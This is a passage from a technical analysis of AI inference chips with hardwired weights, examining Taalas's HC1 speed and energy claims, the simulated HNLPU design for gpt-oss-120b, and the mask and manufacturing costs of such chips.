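The single transistor can't include the adder. HC1 has 6.6 transistors per weight, including those in the SRAM, the attention circuits and everything else. The constant multiply-accumulate circuit that Liu and colleagues designed takes more than 200 transistors, mostly for the addition. One such circuit for each of the 8 billion weights would take about 1.6 trillion transistors, 30 times as many as HC1 has. Many weights must therefore share each adder.

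Weights can share adders without slowing the chip down. At 17,000 tokens a second, the chip uses each weight only once every 59 microseconds and performs about 136 trillion MACs a second. If the clock ran at one gigahertz and each adder handled one product per cycle, 136,000 adders would be enough. An H100 has about twice that many multiply-add circuits.

### Speed and power

Bajic says HC1 runs at 17,000 tokens a second for each user, based on the company's own tests with prompts and replies of 1,000 tokens. Notebookcheck gives the exact figure as 16,960.

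An outside trial of the online demo gave slightly lower speeds. In CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026), the demo reported 19,997 tokens a second for the question "what is 2+2?" but 15,000 to 16,000 for more typical questions. When the reviewer asked for a 100-page book, the chip instead produced a 14-chapter outline of about 1,000 tokens in 0.064 seconds, or 15,651 tokens a second. The demo measured these speeds itself, but a user can easily see that a thousand tokens arrive in a fraction of a second.

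The power figure has less support, because nobody can measure a chip's power through a chatbot. Bajic told The Next Platform that a card uses about 200 watts and a ten-card server uses 2,500 watts. The product page gives the same figure for the server. The ten cards would account for about 2,000 watts, leaving about 500 for the server's ordinary processors and other parts.

At 200 watts and 17,000 tokens a second, the card needs 11.8 mJ per token, or 1.5 pJ per weight used. Including each card's share of the server's power raises this to 14.7 mJ, or 1.8 pJ. At the outside trial's 16,000 tokens a second, the card alone would need 12.5 mJ per token.

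These figures assume that one user's stream is the card's whole output. The chip would use less energy per token if it could serve several users at full speed at once, but each user needs a separate cache, and the chip doesn't have room for many. A context of 2,000 tokens, with 16-bit keys and values, takes 2.1 billion bits, or 12.6 billion transistors of SRAM. If the weights take 8 billion transistors, the rest of the chip can hold at most three such caches, even with no arithmetic circuits. The Next Platform also reports that the card doesn't need batches to reply quickly, so the total is probably not far above 17,000 tokens per second.

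HC1's 11.8 mJ is about a third more than the 8.9 mJ in the worked example for a chip with hardwired weights and its cache in SRAM. The example allowed 1 pJ for each MAC and left out leakage. Taalas has given no breakdown of HC1's energy use, but multiplying by a 3-bit weight should take much less than 1 pJ, so most of the energy probably goes to other things, such as adding up the products, moving activations across a large chip, and leakage.

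The H100, a GPU from 2022, uses 1.4 pJ per MAC at its rated 16-bit peak, almost the same as HC1's 1.5 pJ, and it multiplies wider numbers. HC1 performs 27% as many MACs a second as the H100 does at that peak, on 29% of the power. But HC1 achieves its 1.5 pJ while generating text, when GPUs fall far short of their peak efficiency.

Taalas expects a million tokens to cost about $0.0075, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the server's electricity accounts for about $0.0003 of that, or 4%. The Kaitchup also calculates that HC1 is 13 times cheaper than the chip company Cerebras, which charged $0.10 per million tokens for the same model in February 2026. But this compares Taalas's expected cost with the price Cerebras's customers pay, and The Next Platform was still waiting to see what Taalas would charge.

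### The claim of 73 times the speed at a tenth of the power

Bajic claimed at the launch that HC1 was nearly 10 times faster than the best competitor, cost 20 times less to build and used 10 times less power. A stronger version of the claim then spread online. The forum post *Taalas HC1* compares 17,000 tokens a second with 233 on an NVIDIA H200 and concludes that HC1 is "73x faster at one-tenth the power". Taken literally, that would mean HC1 uses 730 times less energy per token.

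The claim about power doesn't hold for single chips. An H200 is rated at up to 700 watts, 3.5 times as much as an HC1 card. If it drew all 700 watts while producing 233 tokens a second, it would use 3 joules per token, about 255 times as much as HC1. It would probably draw less when generating text for one user. The H100s that Adiletta and colleagues tested drew 34% of their rated power during decode. At that share, an H200 would use about 1 joule per token, or 87 times as much as HC1.

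The speed of 233 tokens a second looks like an H200's speed when it serves one user at a time. Olgun and colleagues read data from an H200's memory at 4.52 terabytes a second. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the GPU can read them all about 280 times a second at most. Generating 233 tokens a second would use about 80% of that bandwidth and leave most of the arithmetic units idle. If it served a batch of users together, the GPU would produce many more tokens with nearly the same memory traffic.

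A Hacker News commenter called vessenes cited NVIDIA's figure of about 12,000 tokens a second for one H200 GPU running a Llama 2 model at 8 bits with batched requests, and guessed that the batch was 100 requests or more. The comment gives the model's size as 12 billion weights, but the nearest Llama 2 model has 13 billion. Assuming 13 billion weights, and throughput inversely proportional to the number of weights, the same GPU would produce about 19,500 tokens a second with an 8-billion-weight model, slightly more than HC1.

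| Chip and model | Tokens per second | Power | Energy per token | Energy per weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, one user, Llama 3.1 8B | 233 | 700 W | 3.0 J | 375 pJ |
| H200, batched, Llama 2 13B | 12,000 | 700 W | 58 mJ | 4.5 pJ |
| The same, scaled to 8 billion weights | 19,500 | 700 W | 36 mJ | 4.5 pJ |
| HC1 card, Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | 200 W | 11.8 mJ | 1.5 pJ |
| HC1 with its share of the server | 17,000 | 250 W | 14.7 mJ | 1.8 pJ |

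On this comparison, HC1 uses about a third as much energy as a GPU with a large batch. The scaling is rough, and the table uses the GPU's rated power. As a check, Chung and colleagues measured the energy used by a different GPU and model. Their best result on a B200 was 4.7 pJ per weight used, also about three times HC1's figure.

The ratio doesn't change much for a whole data centre. Chung and colleagues' result implies that GPUs use about 7 to 9 pJ per weight, including cooling and power conversion. If these add a quarter to the HC1 server's 1.8 pJ, HC1 uses about 2.3 pJ, a quarter to a third as much. For HC1 to use a tenth of a GPU's energy per token, the GPU would have to use about 120 mJ per token, or 15 pJ per weight, which suggests small batches or a poorly loaded server.

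HC1 is still much faster for a single user. If an H200 divides 12,000 tokens a second among 100 users, each gets about 120, and HC1 generates text roughly 140 times as fast. A program that calls a model many times in sequence, or a voice assistant that has to answer at once, might benefit from HC1 even if the chip saved no energy.

### Process, precision, context and quality

HC1 uses an older manufacturing process than the GPUs. TSMC makes the H200 in a process from its 5-nanometre family, in which switching a transistor takes less energy. If moving HC1 to a similar process cut its power by 30%, it would use about 8 mJ per token, which is less than a quarter of the batched H200's energy, instead of a third.

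The difference in precision works the other way. The H200 in the table ran 8-bit weights, while HC1 has 3-bit and 6-bit ones, so part of HC1's saving may come from narrower numbers. A GPU can use narrow numbers too. On the H100 this helped little in practice, as Chung and colleagues found. NVIDIA's Rubin has much faster 4-bit arithmetic, rated at about 0.1 pJ per MAC. Under ideal conditions, with 512 requests in a batch and the worked example's 5 pJ per bit of HBM, a Rubin GPU would use about 9 mJ per token for Llama 3.1 8B:

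- 0.9 mJ for the arithmetic
- 0.3 mJ for its share of the weight fetch
- 8 mJ for reading an average of 1,500 cached tokens

That is less than HC1's 11.8 mJ. Real GPU servers use several times their ideal energy, so HC1 probably still has an advantage, but newer GPUs could shrink it. By then, nearly all the GPU's energy would go to the KV cache, so compressing the cache would save more energy than hardwiring the weights.

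HC1 uses little energy to read its cache but has little room for it. If every transistor that doesn't hold a weight went into SRAM, the chip could store about 7,000 tokens of context at 16 bits per number, or about 29,000 at 4 bits. The real limit must be lower, because the chip also needs adders and control circuits. Llama 3.1 8B accepts up to 128,000 tokens, but a single HC1 card can't hold even 32,000. A GPU can keep a long context in HBM, though reading it takes a lot of energy. The energy comparison therefore applies only to fairly short conversations.

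Bajic acknowledges that rounding the weights to 3 or 6 bits makes HC1's answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU, but he gives no scores. A 3-bit weight has only eight possible values, so rounding can change it considerably, and the 6-bit weights are presumably used where rounding does the most harm. To compare energy at equal quality, one would have to find the smallest model that answers as well on a GPU as the rounded Llama does on HC1. If a model with 4 billion weights were enough, the GPU would need about half the energy per token, and HC1's advantage would shrink from threefold to about 1.5-fold. Without test scores for HC1, one can only guess the size of this correction.

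### Later chips and AMD's purchase

When Taalas launched HC1 in February 2026, it planned two more products. The first was a mid-sized reasoning model on the same generation of silicon, which Bajic expected in the company's labs in the spring. The Next Platform reported that this model would have 20 billion weights and arrive by the summer. The second was a leading-edge model on a second-generation platform, HC2, due in the winter. HC2 would use a standard 4-bit floating-point format instead of HC1's own 3-bit format, which should reduce the loss of quality, and each chip would hold up to 20 billion weights. Neither product appears to have reached the public by early December 2026.

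Taalas has simulated a set of chips with DeepSeek R1 built in, which, according to The Kaitchup, would generate about 12,000 tokens a second for each user at 7.6 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, and The Next Platform guessed that it would need around 35 cards. If each card used 200 watts, as HC1 does, the set would draw 7 kilowatts, and a single stream would use about 0.6 joules per token. The model is a mixture of experts that activates about 37 billion weights per token, so this is about 16 pJ per weight used, ten times HC1's figure. Serving more users at once could lower the energy per weight by keeping more of the cards busy, if there were enough SRAM for their caches.

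In August 2026 AMD (2026), NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, announced an agreement to buy Taalas but did not disclose the price (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026). AMD completed the purchase on 17 November, according to a report for the Korean news site iNews24 (박, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, 2026). The report cites AMD's quarterly filing for a price of about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions that Taalas has yet to meet.

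AMD plans to build Taalas's technology into its line of AI accelerators and to develop systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs. A combined system could, for example, use hardwired chips for the weights of a popular model and GPUs for long contexts and models that change often. AMD has not said whether it will split the work this way, and it did not mention HC1 or HC2 in its August announcement.

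## A design for a 120-billion-weight model stored in metal wiring

Taalas's HC1 holds 8 billion weights on one chip. In August 2025, Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, published a design for a model about fifteen times larger. The design, called the Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit (HNLPU), spreads the weights over 16 chips and stores them in the wiring above the transistors. The team laid out the main circuits for a 5-nanometre process and simulated the whole system, but has not reported making any chips.

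The simulated system uses about 28 mJ per token, which Liu and colleagues say is 1,047 times less than an H100 needs. GPUs that serve many requests at once use far less energy per token than the H100 in that comparison, and the design uses 1.5 to 18 times less than they do.

### How many weights a token uses

The design runs gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. Each of its 36 layers has 128 experts, and a token uses 4 of them. Each expert has three matrices of 2,880 by 2,880 weights, so four experts have 99.5 million weights. The layer's attention matrices add 26.5 million, and the small matrix that chooses the experts adds 0.4 million. A token therefore uses 126.4 million weights per layer, or 4.55 billion across all 36 layers.

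The last matrix, which scores every token in the vocabulary, has 2,880 weights for each token. OpenAI gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so this matrix adds 0.58 billion weights. Processing one token therefore uses about 5.13 billion weights, or 4.4% of the model's 117 billion.

### Counting instead of multiplying

Each output of an expert's matrix is a sum of 2,880 products, and the design computes each sum in a separate circuit called a hardwired neuron. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so each value occurs about 180 times in a neuron on average. The neuron can add the activations that share a weight and multiply the total once, because 3×5 + 3×6 + 3×7 equals 3×(5 + 6 + 7). Without this grouping, it would need 2,880 constant multipliers, followed by adders for 2,880 products.

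Metal embedding, as Liu and colleagues call their method, works in five steps:

1. Each neuron has 16 regions, one for each weight value. A wire carries each activation to the region for its weight. The route of the wire is the only record of the weight.
2. The activations arrive one binary digit at a time, lowest digit first. Each region counts how many of its wires carry a 1.
3. A small fixed circuit in each region multiplies the count by that region's weight.
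4. A short chain of adders sums the 16 results.
5. The neuron repeats this for the next digit, which is worth twice as much, and keeps a running total.

For example, suppose a neuron has six inputs and only two weight values, 3 and −2. The activations 5, 6 and 7 have the weight 3, and the activations 3, 1 and 4 have the weight −2. In binary, the first group is 101, 110 and 111, and the second is 011, 001 and 100.

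| Digit | 1s in the region for 3 | 1s in the region for −2 | Counts times weights | Value of the digit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Highest | 3 | 1 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 4 | 28 |

The contributions add up to 38. Multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding the products gives the same answer: 15 + 18 + 21 − 6 − 2 − 8 = 38.

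A full-size neuron uses 16 small multipliers instead of 2,880, and most of its addition is just counting single bits, which takes much less circuitry than adding 8-bit products.

### One set of transistors for any weights

A chip has its transistors at the bottom and a stack of metal wiring layers above them. The wires that hold the weights use only layers 8 to 11. Everything below layer 8 is the same on all 16 chips, so they can share most of their photomasks, including the most expensive ones.

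The transistors therefore have to suit any set of weights, although nobody knows in advance how many activations each region will receive. So each neuron has 106 counters with 32 inputs each, and the upper wiring assigns the counters to regions. That gives 3,392 inputs for 2,880 activations. In the worst case, each of the 16 regions leaves 31 inputs of its last counter unused, or 496 in total. The neuron then needs 2,880 + 496 = 3,376 inputs, so 106 counters are always enough.

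The format of the weights is a bigger difficulty. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) lists gpt-oss as storing its experts in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 weights has its own scale factor. The same four bits can therefore stand for different numbers in different blocks. A neuron with 2,880 inputs has 90 blocks, and counting activations from several blocks together gives the right sum only if those blocks have the same scale.

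The simplest fix would be to round the weights again, using one scale for the whole neuron. The weights outside the experts, which the released model keeps at 16 bits, would also have to be rounded to 4. Liu and colleagues say they used a 4-bit version of the model, but they don't discuss the scale factors, and they evaluated area, speed, energy and cost but not accuracy. The hardwired model might therefore give somewhat worse answers than the original.

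### How dense the wiring is

In Liu and colleagues' layouts, constant multipliers took 14.3 times the area of an SRAM holding the same weights, while metal embedding took 0.95 times. Metal embedding is therefore about 15 times denser than constant multipliers, and it fits the arithmetic into slightly less area than SRAM needs for storage alone. It also used the least energy of the designs they compared. The conventional design used most of its energy to read the SRAM, and the constant multipliers leaked a lot of current because they covered a large area.

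The same density makes the full system possible. Liu and colleagues estimate that constant multipliers for the whole model would cover 176,000 square millimetres, the area of more than 200 of the largest chips a factory can print. With metal embedding, the weights and their arithmetic take 9,200 square millimetres, and the 16 chips total 13,232 square millimetres.

The estimated area of 9,200 square millimetres may be too small, though. At 138 million transistors per square millimetre, it has room for about 11 transistors per weight. A counter with 32 inputs needs at least 26 full adders, which takes 728 transistors at the usual 28 each, or about 27 per weight allowing for spare inputs. The counters alone would need more than twice the available area. More compact adders could close some of the gap, but the paper doesn't give a transistor count for a neuron. If the area is an underestimate,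 the real system would need more chips and leak more current.

### What the simulation found

In the simulation, the 16 chips produce 249,960 tokens a second. It takes 216 requests to fill the chips, and if those requests share the output equally, each gets about 1,160 tokens a second.

Liu and colleagues estimate the system's power at 6.9 kilowatts, which gives 27.6 mJ per token, or 5.4 pJ per weight used. The table below divides this energy among the system's parts.

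| Part | Share of chip area | Energy per token | Energy per weight used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired weights and their arithmetic | 69% | 4.9 mJ | 0.96 pJ |
| SRAM buffer, mainly for the KV cache | 16% | 5.5 mJ | 1.07 pJ |
| Interface to HBM | 6% | 4.0 mJ | 0.79 pJ |
| Links to other chips | 5% | 3.2 mJ | 0.62 pJ |
| Attention and nonlinear functions | 3% | 2.1 mJ | 0.41 pJ |
| Everything outside the 16 chips | | 7.9 mJ | 1.53 pJ |
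| Total | | 27.6 mJ | 5.4 pJ |

The weight array takes only 18% of the system's power. The 16 chips together draw 4.9 kilowatts, and the system total is almost exactly 1.4 times that, so the remaining 2 kilowatts look like a flat allowance for memory stacks, power conversion and other equipment.

HC1 uses about 1.5 pJ per weight, less than a third as much as the HNLPU, even though HC1 is made with an older process. Every weight in HC1's model takes part in every token, and HC1 has no HBM or links between chips. In the HNLPU, the energy used by links, buffers and idle circuits is spread over only 5.13 billion active weights.

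The simulated workload was also easy. Liu and colleagues tested sequences of 2,000 tokens, but Chung and colleagues found that models generated about 7,000 tokens per reply on average when reasoning through hard problems. gpt-oss-120b caches 36,864 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, caching 2,000 tokens for each of 216 requests would take 32 gigabytes. Half of the model's layers use only a short stretch of recent text, which could reduce this to about 17 gigabytes. The on-chip buffers hold 5 gigabytes in total, so the rest would have to go to HBM.

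At 7,000 tokens of context, reading the cache from HBM at 5 pJ per bit would take 10 to 21 mJ for each new token, whether or not the weights are hardwired.

### What idle experts do to the energy

The weight array needs about 1 pJ per weight used, which is surprisingly high for such simple circuits. Little of this energy goes into the wires. A neuron covers about 230 square micrometres, so a wire inside it might be 15 micrometres long. At today's wire capacitance and 0.7 volts, sending a 16-bit activation along that wire takes about 6 fJ on average, less than 1% of the array's energy.

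Leakage is a more likely explanation. For any token, 124 of the 128 experts in a layer do nothing, but their transistors still leak. Even the active circuits may be idle most of the time. The design runs at 1 gigahertz and 249,960 tokens a second, so about 4,000 clock cycles pass between tokens, and a 16-bit activation needs only 16 cycles to enter a neuron. The array on one chip has room for about 79 billion transistors and draws 77 watts. If all of that power were leakage, each transistor would leak 1.4 nanoamperes at 0.7 volts, which is plausible for fast transistors.

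The energy per weight for other models depends on how the array's power splits between leakage and switching. A dense model of the same size would use all its weights for every token. If the array's power is nearly all leakage, running the dense model on the same hardware at the same speed would hardly change it, and the energy would fall to 0.04 pJ per weight used. If the power is nearly all switching, the array would still need 0.96 pJ per weight, and each chip would draw about 1,700 watts for the array alone, too much to cool easily. Liu and colleagues simulated both kinds of power but published only the total.

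Idle experts keep the chips cool enough to run, but they take up most of the silicon and probably account for most of the energy in the weight array.

### The claim of a 1,047-fold gain

Liu and colleagues compared the 249,960 tokens a second with the 45 tokens a second they measured on a server with one H100. They put the server's power at 1.3 kilowatts, so the server used 29 joules per token, or 5,600 pJ per weight used. That is about 1,200 times the 4.7 pJ that Chung and colleagues measured for Qwen 3 32B on a B200.

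The power figure is reasonable for a server with a 700-watt GPU at full load. Yang and Armour cite Google's measurements, in which total serving energy was about 1.7 times the energy of the active accelerators.

The H100's speed of 45 tokens a second is much too low. In Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025), one H200 generated 190 tokens a second with the same model when it served a single request. An H100 has about 70% of an H200's memory bandwidth, so it should generate about 130. Liu and colleagues say they tuned each system for its best throughput, but they don't say how many requests the H100 served together. The 45 tokens a second may be the speed a single user gets rather than the GPU's total output. In *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, an H100 processes 8,973 tokens a second in total when each user receives 50.

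Batching alone can account for much of the difference. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 requests on an H100 reduced the energy per generated token by a factor of 43 to 47, depending on the model.

Using a single H100 also puts the baseline at a disadvantage. The weights of gpt-oss-120b fill more than 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, which leaves little room for the KV cache. Chung and colleagues could run at most 64 requests at once on one H100. With two, they reached 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%.

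The table below recalculates the advantage with measured speeds. It uses Liu and colleagues' figure of 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 or H200, and scales that up by rated power for the 1,000-watt B200. The B200's speed comes from SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*.

| System | Tokens per second | Power | Energy per token | Energy per weight used | HNLPU's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
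| H100, Liu and colleagues' baseline | 45 | 1.3 kW | 28.9 J | 5,600 pJ | 1,047-fold |
| H200, one request, reply tokens only | 190 | 1.3 kW | 6.8 J | 1,330 pJ | 248-fold |
| H200, 128 requests, reply tokens only | 2,668 | 1.3 kW | 0.49 J | 95 pJ | 18-fold |
| H100, prompt and reply tokens | 8,973 | 1.3 kW | 0.145 J | 28 pJ | 5-fold |
| B200, prompt and reply tokens | 44,489 | 1.86 kW | 0.042 J | 8.1 pJ | 1.5-fold |
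| HNLPU, simulated | 249,960 | 6.9 kW | 0.028 J | 5.4 pJ | |

The last two GPU rows count different tokens from the rows above them. SemiAnalysis used prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, and its totals include both, so only one token in nine is new text. Counting both is fair when comparing a GPU with the HNLPU on that workload, because a prompt token uses as much of the HNLPU's circuits as a reply token does. But GPUs process prompts much more efficiently than they generate replies, so Signal65's 128-request result is the better comparison for short prompts and long replies.

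The HNLPU's figure is also for a context of 2,000 tokens, and it would use more energy with the 8,000-token prompts that the GPUs handled. The figure comes from a simulation at full load, while the GPU results were measured on real hardware and include the effects of software delays.

The GPUs in the SemiAnalysis comparison gave each user 50 tokens a second, while the HNLPU would give each about 1,160. GPUs become less efficient when they reply faster. At 200 tokens a second per user, the H100 processed 2,558 tokens a second in total and used 0.51 joules per token, which raises the HNLPU's energy advantage to 18-fold. No published result in the comparison shows a GPU giving each user close to 1,160 tokens a second with this model.

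The corrected speeds also lower the number of GPUs one HNLPU could replace. Liu and colleagues' figures imply 5,555 H100s, but on the SemiAnalysis workload, 28 H100s or 6 B200s would match the HNLPU's simulated throughput.

### Where the gain comes from

Liu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to removing the energy used to fetch weights. But in their H100 baseline, fetching the active weights for one request takes only about 0.2 joules at 5 pJ per bit, even if the weights outside the experts are stored at 16 bits. This is less than 1% of the 29 joules they measured. Much of the rest probably went to keeping the chip and server running while most of the arithmetic units were idle.

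Fetching weights takes a small part of the total energy in the batched case too. With 128 requests, the GPU reads almost every expert at each step. That is 115 billion weights, which take 2.3 joules to fetch at 5 pJ per bit. Split among the 128 requests, this is 18 mJ per token, about 4% of the H200 server's 0.49 joules.

Avoiding weight fetches saves a larger share of the energy when the rest of the machine is efficient. If a conventional machine matched the HNLPU's efficiency in every other way and served 216 requests together, fetching the experts' weights would add about 11 mJ to the 27.6 mJ per token. Hardwiring the weights would therefore save about 28% of that machine's energy.

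The arithmetic isn't unusually efficient either. The weight array uses 0.96 pJ per weight, which is less than the 1.4 pJ per MAC a whole H100 uses at its rated 16-bit peak, but more than the H100's 0.7 pJ at 8 bits or Rubin's 0.1 pJ at 4 bits.

Most of the HNLPU's advantage over a real GPU therefore comes from keeping data moving through a fixed series of circuits, which keeps the system close to its simulated peak while generating text. Hardwired weights help because the chips never wait for weights to arrive from memory. Better counters or multipliers would save little energy, because even a weight array that used none would only cut the total from 27.6 to 22.7 mJ per token.

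### Work since the first version

Liu and colleagues' January 2026 revision of the paper lowers the estimated cost of developing the chips but repeats the earlier speed and energy results, including the 1,047-fold gain over the H100. It leaves several features to future work, such as error correction, spare circuits to replace faulty ones, and a small set of adjustable weights. For now the design has no way to adapt the model after manufacture, and a wrong connection in the upper wiring would permanently change a weight.

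*Ankhdjet* (2026), a separate project, applies a simpler version of the same idea with an open-source compiler that turns weights of −1, 0 and +1 into a pattern for a chip's photomasks. The resulting memory adds up the products in place, so the chip doesn't have to read the weights out first. The project uses a manufacturing process with public design rules and claims to be the first to submit a circuit of this type for fabrication on such a process. Other groups had already made chips for models with such weights, but they stored the weights in rewritable memory.

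## Mask costs, model turnover and the energy of making the chip

A hardwired chip can't load new weights as a GPU can, so running a better model requires a new chip. The old chip therefore has to recover the money and energy spent on it while people still want its model. The energy is the smaller problem, because a busy HC1 would save as much electricity in one or two weeks as was used to make it. The money is much harder to recover for a large model, and Liu and colleagues' calculation understates the difficulty.

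### Why it costs so much to make chips that all differ

A factory builds a chip layer by layer, printing each layer's pattern from a master plate called a photomask. The 5-nanometre process that Liu and colleagues chose takes about 70 masks, and they estimate that a full set costs around $30 million. A company that sells 300,000 identical chips pays only about $100 per chip for its masks.

A large hardwired model doesn't get this discount, because each of its chips holds different weights. With constant multipliers, gpt-oss-120b would need more than 200 different chips, each with its own mask set, at a total cost of about $6 billion.

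Metal embedding, which stores the weights in wiring above the transistors, reduces mask costs in two ways. It shrinks the model to 16 chips, whose masks would cost $480 million if each chip had its own full set. It also lets all 16 chips share 60 of the 70 masks, because only a few upper layers hold weights. The shared masks include those for the finest layers, and these masks cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, which doesn't pass through a transparent mask, so their masks have to be mirrors.

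The estimates for the masks imply these prices:

- The 60 shared masks cost about $28 million.
- The 10 masks that differ cost about $2.3 million per chip, or $37 million for all 16.

Wafers, testing, packaging, design tools and licences add $119 million, which brings the first build to $184 million. Updating the weights reuses the shared masks and costs about $44 million. In January 2026 Liu and colleagues lowered their estimate for the first build to $59–124 million.

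The August 2025 version also has estimates for other models:

| Model | Weights | First build | Cost per billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | $38 million | $4.8 million |
| QwQ | 32 billion | $69 million | $2.2 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | $184 million | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | $353 million | $0.5 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | $462 million | $0.5 million |

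The cost per weight falls as models get larger because the shared masks cost the same however many chips use them. The $38 million for the 8-billion-weight model is close to the $30 million Taalas spent developing HC1, though HC1 uses an older process with cheaper masks.

### Taalas's two layers and two months

Taalas says it changes less of the chip, and SiliconANGLE reports that only two of its 100-plus layers differ from one model to the next. At the $0.23 million per mask implied by Liu and colleagues' figures, two masks would cost about half a million dollars. 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese news report, calculates that a trillion-weight model would fit on 50 chips with 20 billion weights each. Those chips would need 100 new masks, or about $23 million. The price could be higher if Taalas's two layers have finer wiring than the upper layers in the HNLPU.

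Paresh Kharya of Taalas told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a customised chip in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, customised chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million.

Taalas also says it can turn a model it has never seen into working hardware in two months. A wafer often spends about three months in the factory at these process generations, so the company probably keeps part-finished wafers in stock and adds the last layers for each order. Liu and colleagues propose the same method for their updates. The two-month claim is plausible, but Taalas hasn't publicly shown a second model.

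Designing a new programmable chip takes much longer. OpenAI began work on its inference chip, Jalapeño, in mid-2024 and unveiled it in June 2026 (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño*). But the chip isn't tied to one set of weights, so OpenAI doesn't have to manufacture new chips for each new model.

### Testing the ownership calculation

Liu and colleagues estimated that owning 10,000 H100s for three years would cost $530 million, including electricity and buildings, while owning their hardwired system would cost $186 million, or $275 million with two yearly updates. By their estimate, the hardwired system would produce 12.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the GPUs without updates and 8.6 times as many with them.

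These ratios depend on how many systems the money buys. The discussion section assumes that a factory makes a single HNLPU, but the cost table uses the output and power draw of eight (55.2 kilowatts, at 6.9 kilowatts each). If the company built only one, the advantage would fall to about 1.6-fold, or 1.1-fold with updates.

The calculation has a bigger problem on the GPU side. It assumes the same 45 tokens a second per H100 as the energy comparison, so the 10,000 GPUs produce only 450,000 tokens a second. In *Serving gpt-oss-120b at 5.8 ms TPOT with two RNGD cards*, the chip start-up FuriosaAI reports 5.8 milliseconds per token for the same model on two of its own cards. That is 172 tokens a second for one stream, before any gain from batching.

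The table below recalculates output per dollar using SemiAnalysis' H100 speeds of 2,558 tokens a second when each user receives 200 a second, and 8,973 when each receives 50. The cost per GPU is unchanged.

| Assumption | HNLPU's advantage, no updates | With yearly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Eight systems, H100 at 45 tokens a second (as published) | 12.7-fold | 8.6-fold |
| One system, H100 at 45 | 1.6-fold | 1.1-fold |
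| Eight systems, H100 at 2,558 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Eight systems, H100 at 8,973 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Against a realistic baseline, eight systems cost 4 to 23 times as much as the GPUs they replace. The hardwired system would still answer each user several times faster, and some customers might pay for the speed.

More use would spread the fixed costs over more tokens. If an H100 costs about $53,000 over three years, the first build and two updates cost as much as 5,100 H100s. At 8,973 tokens a second each, those GPUs would process 4 trillion tokens a day, prompts included. A company would need at least roughly that much demand for one model before the HNLPU became cheaper.

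The January 2026 revision claims a larger cost advantage, 41.7 to 80.4 times, over H100 clusters of the size OpenAI might run. But it repeats the claim that one system matches 5,555 H100s, so it still assumes 45 tokens a second per GPU. If nothing else in the calculation changed, an H100 at 2,558 tokens a second would reduce the advantage to between 0.7 and 1.4 times, making the two options cost about the same.

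### The energy of making a chip

Chip factories use very roughly 2 to 3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity for each square centimetre of wafer at the 7- to 3-nanometre generations. At 3 kWh per square centimetre, the 8.15 square centimetres of an HC1 take about 24 kWh.

A working chip takes more energy than that, because the factory also processes silicon that it throws away. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres and takes about 2,120 kWh to process, but only around 60 chips of this size fit on it, and some of those have defects. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is e^(−D × area), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With D at 0.1, 44% of the chips work, or about 26 per wafer, so the factory uses about 80 kWh, or 290 megajoules, per working chip.

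Liu and colleagues' carbon figures suggest that 80 kWh may be too low. Two yearly updates raise their three-year emissions from 780 to 794 tonnes. If each update replaces the 128 chips in eight systems, that is about 55 kilograms per chip. Their operating emissions imply about 0.38 kilograms per kWh, so 55 kilograms corresponds to roughly 145 kWh. The 55 kilograms probably includes emissions from process gases, materials and memory as well as factory electricity.

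HC1 uses 11.8 mJ per token, while a well-batched H200 would use about 36 mJ for a model of the same size. At a saving of about 24 mJ per token, HC1 makes up for the 290 megajoules used to manufacture it after about 12 billion tokens, or eight days at 17,000 tokens a second. If manufacturing took 145 kWh (522 megajoules) per chip, this would take 15 days.

A chip that is busy only part of the time takes longer. Taalas hasn't published HC1's idle power, so the last column below assumes 50 watts, a quarter of its full-load power.

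| Share of the time busy | Break-even with no idle power | Break-even with 50 watts idle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 days | 8 days |
| 50% | 16 days | 18 days |
| 20% | 41 days | 79 days |
| 10% | 81 days | never |
| 1% | 2.2 years | never |

At 50 watts, a chip that is busy less than about 11% of the time uses more energy while idle than it saves while working. The owner can avoid this by switching the chip off when it is idle, since mask ROM keeps the weights without power.

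The break-even time also depends on the GPU. A busy HC1 would break even in two days against a poorly loaded GPU that uses 120 mJ per token, and in 24 days against a newer one that uses 20 mJ. If the owner had to buy new hardware anyway, HC1 would be ahead from the start, because making an H200 takes a chip of about the same size plus HBM. But a GPU has to be made only once to run several generations of models.

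The electricity saved isn't worth much. HC1 saves about 410 watts when busy, or roughly $290 a year at 8 cents per kWh. If two new masks cost half a million dollars, it would take a year of electricity savings from about 1,700 cards to cover them. Most of the financial case has to come from cheaper hardware or faster replies.

### Yield when every chip is different

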